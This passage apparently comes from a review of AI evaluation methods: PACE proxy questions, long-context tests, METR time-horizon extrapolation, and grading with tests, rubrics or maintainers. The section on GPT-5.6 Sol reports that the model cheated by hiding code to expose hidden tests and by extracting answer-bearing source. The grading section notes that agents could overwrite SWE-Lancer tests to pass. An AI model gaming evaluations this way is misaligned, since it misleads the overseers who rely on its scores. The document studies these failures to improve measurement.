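Part of the budget of 100 goes to the questions with the highest relevance, and the rest to those with the highest relevance multiplied by leverage. Each group then produces its own prediction through a linear regression, which finds weights w such that

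ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

comes as close as possible to the calibration models' target scores. Fitting 100 separate weights to 13 or 14 models would be hopeless, because infinitely many sets of weights would fit perfectly. Song and colleagues get round this by summarising each model's answers as its position on a few patterns and by penalising large weights. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two groups' predictions.

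The target scores are uncertain. A score of 70% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points. To allow for this, Song and colleagues use the *bootstrap*. They draw 300 random sets of tasks from the target, with repeats allowed, recalculate every model's score on each set, and fit the regression to all 300 sets of scores. Without this step, the average error over the four targets rises from 3.80 to 4.57 points and the average rank correlation falls from 0.81 to 0.66.

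It is odd that the bootstrap helps so much. For one model with B resampled scores y₁ to y_B, whose average is ȳ,

(ŷ − y₁)² + … + (ŷ − y_B)² = B(ŷ − ȳ)² + constant

so the regression behaves as if it had seen only the average, which is almost identical to the original score. The other effect is to make the penalty on large weights count for less. Yet the bootstrap raised the rank correlation on SWE-bench Verified from 0.39 to 0.67. If such a small change to the fit can do that, the ranking on this benchmark is probably fragile.

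The last step is to test the method on models that weren't used to fit it. Song and colleagues set aside one of the 14 models, choose the questions and fit the regression using the other 13, and then predict the missing model's score. They repeat this for each model. Since each round may choose a different 100 questions, the results measure how well the procedure works rather than any fixed list of questions.

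### What 100 questions predicted

All four targets come from the same scaffold, OpenHands. SWE-bench Multimodal consists of bug reports with images such as screenshots, and in SWT-bench, an agent must write a test that exposes a reported bug. The last column of the table shows how often a separate version of the regression identified the better of two models.

| Target | Mean error (points) | Rank correlation | Correct pairs |
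|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 78.5% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85.4% |
| SWT-bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90.1% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84.4% |

Song and colleagues estimate that the single-turn questions cost much less than 1% of a full evaluation, and about a hundredth of the cost of predicting equally well from a random sample of the target's own tasks. At their prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost $595, and the 100 questions that replace them cost less than $2.50. The proportional saving is smaller for cheaper targets. GAIA costs about $63 to run in full, and its 100 questions cost slightly more than 1% of that.

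These figures exclude the cost of calibration, which requires running each calibration model on the target and on the whole pool of questions. Running all 19 benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost about $890, more than SWE-bench Verified itself. An evaluator who uses a published list of questions avoids this expense, but one who wants to choose new questions as models change has to pay it again for each model added.

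The number of questions makes little difference. With 25, the average error was 4.02 points and the rank correlation was 0.83, slightly higher than with 100. With 400, the error fell to 3.30 and the correlation rose to 0.87. Since 25 questions do nearly as well as 100, they probably measure a few broad differences between models rather than many separate skills.

### A small error can hide a poor ranking

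SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error in the table but also the weakest rank correlation. This can happen when all the models have similar scores. Suppose five models score 70%, 71%, 72%, 73% and 74%. If we predict each score by averaging the other four, we will be wrong by only 1.5 points on average. But the predictions will rank the models in reverse order, because leaving out a high score lowers the average of the rest.

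Now suppose the five models score 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90%. A proxy that is off by 5 points on every score still ranks them perfectly, because the scores are 15 points apart. This proxy is a far better test than the one in the first example, even though its error is more than three times as large.

A mean error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well a simple guess would do. One way to compare them is

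improvement = 1 − (proxy's error / error from guessing the mean)

which is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for one that does no better than the guess. Song and colleagues don't report the error from guessing the mean, but their comparison with the *lasso*, a regression that sets many weights to zero, gives some idea. On SWE-bench Verified the lasso had a rank correlation of just 0.15, so it could barely order the models at all, and yet its mean error was only 2.82 points. The 14 scores are almost certainly close together. PACE's error of 2.09 is about a quarter lower, which is a much more modest achievement than an error of two points suggests.

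PACE looks better across all four targets. With the heaviest penalty that Song and colleagues tried, the lasso had an average rank correlation of 0.00 and an average error of 7.49 points. A penalty that heavy probably makes the lasso predict nearly the same score for every model. PACE's average error was 3.80 points, about 49% lower. The questions clearly contain some information about agent performance, but we can't tell precisely how much from results on 14 models without error bars.

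The pairwise results matter most to someone choosing between models. On SWE-bench Verified, PACE picks the wrong model more than one time in five.

### Testing programmers with visual puzzles

The SWE-bench Verified tasks contain only text, but 65 of the 100 questions that replace them involve images, including 34 about screenshots of web pages and 29 visual puzzles. Only seven of the 100 test writing code. The proxy for SWT-bench consists of 56 planning problems and 44 questions about images. It includes no programming, yet it has the highest pairwise accuracy of the four proxies.

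Song and colleagues explain that most of the calibration models can already answer the coding questions, so these no longer separate strong models from weak ones, but the visual questions do. As with full-length tasks, a question that every model gets right doesn't help rank them, however relevant it looks.

There may also be a simpler reason. Some of the 14 models, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, work only with text, so if they scored badly on the visual questions, the proxy may partly be measuring which models can accept images. The Claude, GPT and Gemini models can, and if they are also the better agents in this group, image questions will predict agent scores even if visual ability has nothing to do with programming. The proxy would then greatly underestimate an excellent programming model that couldn't process images. A developer could also raise a model's predicted score by teaching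 it to read screenshots, without making it better at fixing bugs.

A selected question only has to separate these particular models, so the selected questions shouldn't be read as a list of the skills an agent needs, though Song and colleagues describe them as a profile of each target's demands. The proxy also fails the necessity condition for a rule-out test, because a system that is bad at visual puzzles can still be able to attack a network.

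Few of PACE's questions test error recovery. There are three out of 100 for GAIA, three for SWE-bench Verified, two for SWE-bench Multimodal and none for SWT-bench. These questions are short and self-contained, so they can't show whether a model notices during a long task that it made a mistake earlier. PACE can still predict scores as long as models that are good at puzzles also tend to be good at recovering from errors, but a new model may not fit this pattern.

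### Models unlike the calibration group

Song and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions depend on the calibration models being representative of future ones, and that errors may grow for a model with a different design or kind of training. They recommend updating the set of calibration models periodically. They also warn that a developer who knows the 100 questions could train a model to answer them.

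PACE may also fail to distinguish between much stronger models. It favours questions that some of today's models get right and others get wrong, and a later generation may answer nearly all of them correctly. Two models that give the same 100 answers get the same prediction, even if one completes twice as many agent tasks.

Weaker models can also differ from the ones used to calibrate PACE. Song and colleagues suggest using PACE to monitor a model during training, but all 14 calibration models were finished models. A half-trained model might know a great deal but be unable to use tools reliably, and its answers to the questions might not show this. APTBench is better suited to monitoring training because its developers designed it for unfinished models and compared its scores with how those models performed once finished.

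A prediction from single-turn questions also cannot account for the scaffold, because the model answers the questions without one. The prediction is the same whichever scaffold the model later uses. On Online Mind2Web, the models ranked differently with two scaffolds, so no set of single-turn answers could predict both rankings without separate calibration for each scaffold.

### Long texts and long runs

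Several benchmarks test how well models handle long texts. These might predict agent performance better than puzzles predict programming, because their relevance is more obvious, as an agent has to keep track of a record that grows with every step. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) checked whether these benchmarks predict agent performance.

Ten models took three static tests, in which a model receives all the text at once and answers once. LongBench v2 covers tasks such as answering questions about long documents, HELMET adds summaries and citations, and MRCR tests whether a model can keep track of repeated references across a long text. The same models then worked as agents on 496 tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. They had the tools for all four types of task available on every task, so the tool descriptions and the record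 of a run could together approach 128,000 tokens.

Li and colleagues found that the static tests correlated only weakly with agent performance. The one moderate correlation was between MRCR and the reasoning tasks, which mostly involve extracting figures from long documents and calculating with them. The correlation was minimal for coding and tool use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average on the static tests but ranked sixth as an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got less than half of Gemini's score on MRCR but ranked second as an agent.

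However, their correlation is flawed because it ignores which model in each pair did better. They correlated the size of the gap between the two models on the static test with the size of the gap on the agent tasks. A static test that ranked all ten models backwards, but with the right gaps between them, would get a perfect correlation.

Ranking the models directly from the published scores gives more mixed results. The rank correlation with average agent performance is only 0.09 for MRCR and 0.33 for LongBench v2, which supports the conclusion. But it is 0.68 for HELMET, about the same as PACE's correlation on SWE-bench Verified. Ten models are too few to rely heavily on any of these correlations, but they don't show that every static test is useless.

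The result doesn't contradict PACE either. Li and colleagues used whole benchmarks as designed, which may predict agent scores badly even when they look relevant. Song and colleagues instead chose individual questions and weights that matched known agent scores. A collection fitted this way may predict well even if its questions are irrelevant, as long as new models resemble old ones.

### What a single answer leaves out

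A question can test whether a model knows something, such as which command installs a package. It can also test local judgement, such as whether a patch will work or which search should come next. A model that lacks these abilities will probably do badly on a long agent task. Kimi K2 chose the right remedy in 86% of APTBench's items about installation errors, which is useful to know about a model that can't yet act as an agent.

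But other people had already noticed the installation errors in those items and described them in writing. An agent has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which of its own earlier steps caused it and decide whether to go back. Questions written from successful runs rarely require this, because each one starts partway through someone else's run that went on to succeed.

Two models with the same score on single-turn questions can complete tasks at very different rates. Suppose each model chooses the right step 95% of the time when it sees a recorded history, and a task takes 20 steps. One model never repairs its mistakes, so it completes the task 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. The other repairs four out of five mistakes, so only 1% of its steps do lasting damage, and it completes the task 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the time.

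Real agents have trouble with their own histories. In ChainSWE, agents fixed far fewer bugs when they inherited their own earlier changes than when they started from clean code. Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they made agents keep working until the record of the run reached a set length. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the third-best score on MRCR, which tests how well a model keeps track of a long text supplied by someone else, but its success rate on tool-use tasks fell from 49% with a 64,000-token record to 30% at 128,000 tokens. Some of this drop may come from forcing an agent to continue after it had finished, but Li and colleagues also found that the growing history interfered with answers that had been right earlier.

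An evaluator could write questions from the tested model's own runs, including the failed ones, that ask the model what it should do next. These questions might show whether the model notices its own mistakes, but someone would have to pay for the runs first.

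## Estimating performance on long tasks from shorter ones

An evaluator can also run the agent only on shorter tasks and use the decline in its success rate as tasks get longer to extrapolate to the longest ones. This requires a single measure of length for tasks as different as looking up a fact and training a classifier. METR uses the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. A system's *time horizon* is the task length, measured this way, at which its chance of success falls to a stated level, usually 50%.

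### The curve and the data behind it

If a task takes a person time t, METR models a system's chance of completing it as

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

where h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. When t equals h, p is 50% whatever the slope. On a task three times as long as the horizon, p is 25% if b is 1 and 37% if b is 0.5. This is the Rasch model again, except that the logarithm of human time replaces the estimated difficulty and b sets how much each doubling of length matters. The horizon for any other success rate p is

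t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a 2026 note by Alexander Barry, 66 are very short, 157 come from a collection of mostly software tasks called HCAST, and five are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. The tasks range in length from one second to more than 20 hours.

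People typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long, while the ordinary average would be five. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's figure instead.

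METR fits the curve to each system separately, choosing the h and b that make the recorded results most likely. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, some much larger than others, so METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the size of its family. A family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a task that is alone in its family, instead of 16 times.

The confidence interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. The middle 95% of the horizons from many such rounds form the interval. It accounts for chance in which tasks METR included, but not for error in the human times.

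### Extrapolating for Claude Opus 4.5

On the original suite of 170 tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. These two values determine the slope:

b = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58

For an 8-hour task, (480/289)^0.58 is about 1.34, so the chance of success is 1/2.34, or about 43%. For a 167-hour task, roughly a month of full-time work, the same calculation gives about 11%.

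These two predictions deserve very different amounts of trust. METR has tasks of around eight hours, but none longer than 30. To see how much the 167-hour figure depends on the choice of curve, we can try another one, the Weibull curve from survival analysis:

p = 0.5^[(t/h)^k]

With k ≈ 0.48, it also passes through 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 289 minutes.

| Human time | METR's curve | Weibull curve |
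|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 41% |
| 30 hours | 26% | 19% |
| 167 hours | 11% | 2% |

The Weibull curve and METR's curve differ by two points at 8 hours and by a factor of about five at 167 hours. METR's data give little reason to prefer either. When Barry hid one family of tasks at a time and used each curve to predict the hidden results, the two did about equally well.

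The 167-hour prediction would be uncertain even if we knew the right curve. METR's 95% interval for this horizon, h, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With the slope fixed, the prediction rises from 7% at the low end of that interval to 23% at the high end.

Extrapolating towards very short tasks doesn't work either. METR's curve gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which is implausible for a system that completes half of all five-hour tasks. Thomas Kwa explains in a January 2026 METR note that nobody can fit a 99% horizon to this suite. Doing so would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of tasks were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

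### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The human times for most of the longest tasks are only estimates, and Barry's analysis suggests that 80% of METR's estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at 16 hours could therefore take a person 4 hours.

Errors like this don't cancel out. The tasks listed as longest are there partly because someone overestimated how long they take, so a system that completes them appears to have a longer horizon than it does. Barry tried to correct for the noise by adding more, measuring the effect, and extrapolating back to no noise. This suggested that the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 should be 25% to 40% lower, though he warns against relying on the number. Treating every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered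 recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

Failures on easy tasks can also distort the horizon for hard ones. If the curve gives a system a 99.9% chance of passing a one-minute task and the system fails, the fitting method penalizes the curve heavily. Flattening the whole curve reduces this penalty but moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Barry showed this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Its results were strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

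METR accidentally made this flattening worse. Until March 2026, its software penalised steep slopes, which is a common way to keep a statistical model from fitting noise. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters even more than the choice of curve. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public reduces the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7. The five RE-Bench problems account for most of that difference. These problems involve optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

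### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of cheating

A few long tasks can determine the horizon, so it can depend heavily on how an evaluator scores runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

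| How METR scored the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

None of these answers is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so scoring the run as a failure can underestimate its ability. Scoring the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

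METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust, so the horizon could not support a decision about GPT-5.6 Sol on its own. METR instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models.

### What a time horizon does and doesn't mean

Kwa's note corrects several common misreadings of time horizons. A five-hour horizon means that a system can replace five hours of human work half the time, not that it can work unattended for five hours. Agents are usually much faster than people on tasks they complete. People also can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. Kwa also says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

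Each task must also be a single piece of work. METR considers a thousand one-hour mathematics problems to be a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes the next problem.

The 50% is an average over tasks, and a system doesn't have an even chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. If runs were independent and followed the fitted curve, all of a model's runs on a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. The observed figure was 83%. More attempts will therefore help a system less than one would expect from its average success rate.

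The curve also can't show whether an agent becomes more likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that the risk of failure per minute of human time is constant, which gives each system a half-life. This is the Weibull curve with k = 1. Later fits gave values of k below 1, and Ord concluded that the risk falls as the task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a k below 1 doesn't imply a falling risk. Suppose every task has a constant risk, high for some and low for others. An agent will rarely finish the long high-risk tasks, so its successes on long tasks are mostly on low-risk ones. Average success then declines slowly, just as it would if the risk fell within each task. A rising risk within each task can also produce the same curve.

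Repeated runs of the same tasks provide some of the missing information. For the five models with the longest horizons on the original suite, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling risk. This finding depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and on the newer suite the result varied with how METR had obtained the human times. A direct test would run the same task at several lengths. Until someone does this, the curve can't show whether errors compound within a task, and it shouldn't be used to predict what happens when a particular project doubles in size.

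### Can the horizon separate the best models?

METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) argues in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this range is too wide to tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. METR's staff largely agree about the noise, and one of them, David Rein, called the measurement "extremely noisy".

Kwa replies that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. If METR happened to choose unusually easy tasks, it would overestimate every model's horizon, but the order would stay the same. This argument works well for models in the middle of the range but much less well at the top, where two models may both complete nearly every task and leave only a few that could separate them. Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the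 previous best. The solution is to add harder tasks, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that even the enlarged suite is nearly saturated.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about rapid AI progress, objects to the 50% level itself. He points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the existing tasks still leave plenty of room to measure improvement if the bar is 80% or 95%. The 80% horizon has the advantage of falling at lengths where METR has many more tasks, at least for today's best models. But it depends heavily on which curve is fitted. Barry found that reasonable alternatives could double it, and Kwa notes that doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because a two-parameter curve can't fit both ends separately.

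### Using people's reliability as the bar

People fail long tasks too, so a fixed 50% bar may be the wrong way to judge when AI reaches human level. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes comparing each model with METR's human baseliners instead. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits the same kind of curve to the people's results and finds the length at which the two curves cross. If the model has horizon h₁ and slope b₁, and the people have h₂ and b₂, the crossing is at

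ln t = (b₁ ln h₁ − b₂ ln h₂) / (b₁ − b₂)

The people's 50% horizon was 98 minutes, compared with 137 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was more reliable than the people on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. On longer tasks the people did better, because their success rate declined more slowly as task length increased. Measured by this crossover point, AI horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

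For Claude Opus 4.5, the crossing was at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The formula divides by the difference between the model's slope (about 0.58) and the people's (0.55), which is almost zero. The post warns against taking the figure seriously and shows how easily it changes. METR's fitted curve gives people a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task. If better-motivated people would have managed 50%, the crossing drops to 36 minutes.

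METR replies that the baseliners had little incentive to finish long tasks and often failed for reasons unrelated to their ability. This seems a decisive reason not to use the current data as the standard, but a comparison with human reliability would still be useful if METR paid skilled people enough to persist.

The quality of the human data also affects METR's measure. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the baseliners were a small and biased sample. If they were all slow by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but b and the rate of growth would stay the same. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope, and it would be hard to notice when most of the long tasks have no human times.

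### Do different kinds of work share a slope?

METR's research offers less support than it may seem to for using the decline in performance on longer software tasks to predict the decline in a kind of work with few long tests. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied the organisation's method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly close to those for software, while horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. At those ratios, a five-hour software horizon corresponds to 3 to 7.5 minutes of computer use.

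Even if h doubles at similar rates for two kinds of work as new models appear, the two could have very different values of b, the slope that measures how fast success falls with task length.

Sometimes success hardly depends on task length. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of a low correlation between human time and success in video understanding. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect the hours of work. Kwa says he still doesn't know why. When b is close to zero, a small change in measured success changes the horizon greatly, so the horizon is useless as a summary.

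Even within software, real work can differ from test tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons on real research tasks. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's data are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length, since someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster than METR's baseliners, but that would still leave a gap of three to four times. The size of the gap is uncertain because METR has not measured these models, so Naam's comparison figures are predictions from a general capability index. Some gap is still plausible, because real work is often vaguely specified and connected to other work, and METR has also found that agents do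 worse on messier tasks.

### Extending the trend to future models

Researchers also extrapolate from today's models to future ones. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and extends it to find when the horizon would reach 167 and 2,000 hours. It leaves out models with 50% horizons above 16 hours. It says the dates show what would happen if the trend continued and are not a forecast of when AI will replace software products.

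Small differences in the trend can change forecasts substantially. Going from a 12-hour horizon to 167 hours takes about 3.8 doublings. That is about two years at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, but 11 months at the rate of one every 89 days that METR estimated from models released since 2024. Kwa considers the long-run trend the paper's most important result. It is better established than any single model's horizon because it covers several orders of magnitude, so errors of a factor of two matter much less.

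He is more cautious about what horizons of months or years would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, but most human projects of that length involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that a system does as well as an employee with regular feedback from a manager, or that it needs no feedback at all. METR has no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a person, so it can't tell from its data which is right.

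METR last added a model to its chart in May 2026. The model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR noted that measurements of longer horizons are unreliable. It has since tried other measures. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and people achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. On a contest to train a small language model faster, six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and about $3,300. In November 2026, METR published a study of the pace of progress at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), the study relied on an index of benchmark scores, and METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate real improvement.

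### When extrapolating by length is reasonable

The method is safest for predicting success at task lengths between those the evaluator has tested. If a system has results on many 2-hour and 16-hour tasks, predicting its success on similar 8-hour tasks requires few assumptions. Predicting success on tasks somewhat longer than the longest one tested can also be reasonable if different curves give similar estimates. The estimates of 41% and 43% for Opus 4.5 are close enough for most purposes, but 2% and 11% are not.

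The shorter tasks must also cover a wide enough range. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to be nonlinear, and found it almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes but close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An evaluator who ran only tasks of 2 to 30 minutes would see almost no decline in success as tasks got longer, and might predict success on tasks far beyond the system's ability. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relation stays linear beyond the current tasks, where it could flatten or steepen again.

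Borrowing the slope from earlier models can reduce the number of runs. In Barry's tests, a single slope for every model predicted unseen results better than a separate slope for each, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it generally did better. The evaluator then only has to estimate h. If a new model passes 75% of one-hour tasks,

h = 60 × 3^(1/b) minutes

A slope of 0.8 gives a horizon of about 4 hours and a 36% chance of success on an 8-hour task. Opus 4.5's slope of 0.58 gives 6.6 hours and 47%. Borrowing a slope to save testing therefore introduces its own error, even when the slope comes from a recent model. For a different kind of work, the evaluator needs tasks from that work, including some long ones, to estimate the slope.

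Before relying on the method, an evaluator can hold out the results on the longest tasks that existing models have already attempted, fit the curve to the rest and compare its predictions with the held-out results. This requires no new runs. It can justify a prediction at 16 hours if there are enough tasks of that length, but no test on METR's present suite can justify one at 167 hours.

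## Scoring results without expert reviewers

The methods so far all take each run's score as given, but the scoring rule is also a proxy. For example, testing a bug fix stands in for the judgement of a programmer who knows the project and has read the fix.

Evaluators can run *hidden tests*, programs that check the agent's work and that the agent can't see. They can give a language model a *rubric*, a list of requirements, and have it mark the work. Or they can ask experts to read everything. The table compares the three methods, using figures from Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), who created *PaperBench*, the test mentioned earlier in which agents reproduce research papers.

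| | Hidden tests | Rubric and language model | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per run | Close to zero | $66 on PaperBench | Tens of hours on PaperBench |
| Speed | Usually minutes | Much faster than a person | Often days |
| Work in advance | Writing tests that accept any correct solution | Several weeks per paper on PaperBench | Finding qualified people |
| What it can miss | Anything the tests don't cover, such as readability | Faults outside the rubric, and code that only looks right | Bugs that appear only when the code runs |

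### Two ways a benchmark can go wrong

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) sets two conditions for a sound agent benchmark. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the skill being tested. *Outcome validity* means that a positive score indicates a completed task.

SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of freelance programming jobs, failed the first condition. Its tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. The agent could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

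KernelBench, in which agents write fast routines for graphics processors, failed the second. Its grader ran each routine on random numbers but never changed the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Routines that would have failed on other inputs therefore passed, and the benchmark overestimated the share of correct routines by about 31 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven, so at least four had both.

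Grading errors can also make agents look worse than they are. Of the 46 OSWorld tasks that use the Chrome browser, 13 had stopped working because the websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.

In a test of dangerous capabilities, a grader that is too lenient makes agents look more dangerous than they are. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites, and one of its attacks makes a database pause so that the attacker can learn something from the delay. The grader only checked the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its request, even if the database never ran it. This flaw inflated performance by 32.5 points. The benchmark's developers found another bug when they noticed that agents passed one kind of attack every time, which suggests that looking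 closely at suspiciously easy or impossible tasks is a simple way to find bugs.

### When code passes its tests

Even sound tests may cover only part of what makes code usable. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points at 95% confidence.

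METR staff then read one of the agent's patches (proposed code changes) for each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the original work took.

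Four patches are very little evidence. Even if half of all test-passing patches were good enough, a sample of four would contain no good ones about 6% of the time. The reviewers also weren't the people who run the projects.

METR (2026) addressed both problems by recruiting four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, without being told who or what had written each patch. METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so their decisions were either noisy or stricter than the original decisions.

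To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24 points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so a raw 34% could become anything from 42% to 62% after adjustment. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. But the gap is large with or without the adjustment, and it appeared in all three projects.

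The scoring rule also affects time horizons. On these problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers. METR warns that both figures are unstable because the problems cover a narrow range of lengths.

Each model had one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch, so METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. Some rejections were for code that didn't work, but others were only for poor style.

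For safety purposes, it matters why experts would reject an AI system's work. A criminal doesn't care whether an attack program follows a project's style guide, so testing whether the attack works may measure that threat better than a maintainer's opinion does. If the worry is instead that AI systems will take over software or AI development, work that experts would reject is much weaker evidence of danger.

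### Grading research code without running it

PaperBench shows what an evaluator loses by leaving out part of the scoring. Starace and colleagues wrote each paper's rubric with one of its authors and divided the work into 8,316 small requirements across the 20 papers. A language model marks each requirement as met or not met, and the score is a weighted average of these marks.

The requirements are of three types. For a paper on predicting which examples a model will forget, one requirement is that the agent has written code to generate a specific set of predictions. Another is that the code for a particular method has run on every model and dataset in the paper. A third is that the recorded results show the same effect as in the paper, a drop in accuracy after removing one part of the method. To check the last two types, the evaluator runs a copy of the agent's work on a fresh machine.

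PaperBench Code-Dev, a variant, skips this step and grades only whether the code appears correct. It needs no graphics processors, and grading costs about $10 per paper instead of $66. Starace and colleagues also expect that runs could be half as long. The cost of an evaluation, including grading, would fall from about $9,320 to $4,200.

OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev but 24.4% on the full benchmark. An evaluator could correct for a constant difference, but the two scores had a correlation of only 0.48, so the code score accounts for about 23% of the variation in the full score. This correlation is for o1 alone, so it doesn't show how well Code-Dev would rank different models. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a preliminary, noisy indication.

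*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) cuts the cost further by using only a subset of the Code-Dev papers. It also stops each run after an hour, because the original agents improved little after that. If a newer agent kept making progress for ten hours, its score would reflect only the first hour.

The language model also makes marking errors. On attempts that people had graded by hand, PaperBench's usual judge marked about 83% of the requirements correctly. The stronger judge cost 12 times as much and was barely more accurate, at about 84%.

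Even random errors distort the scores. Suppose the judge gets 17% of the requirements wrong, whether or not the agent met them. If the agent really met a share s of them, its expected score is

0.83 × s + 0.17 × (1 − s)

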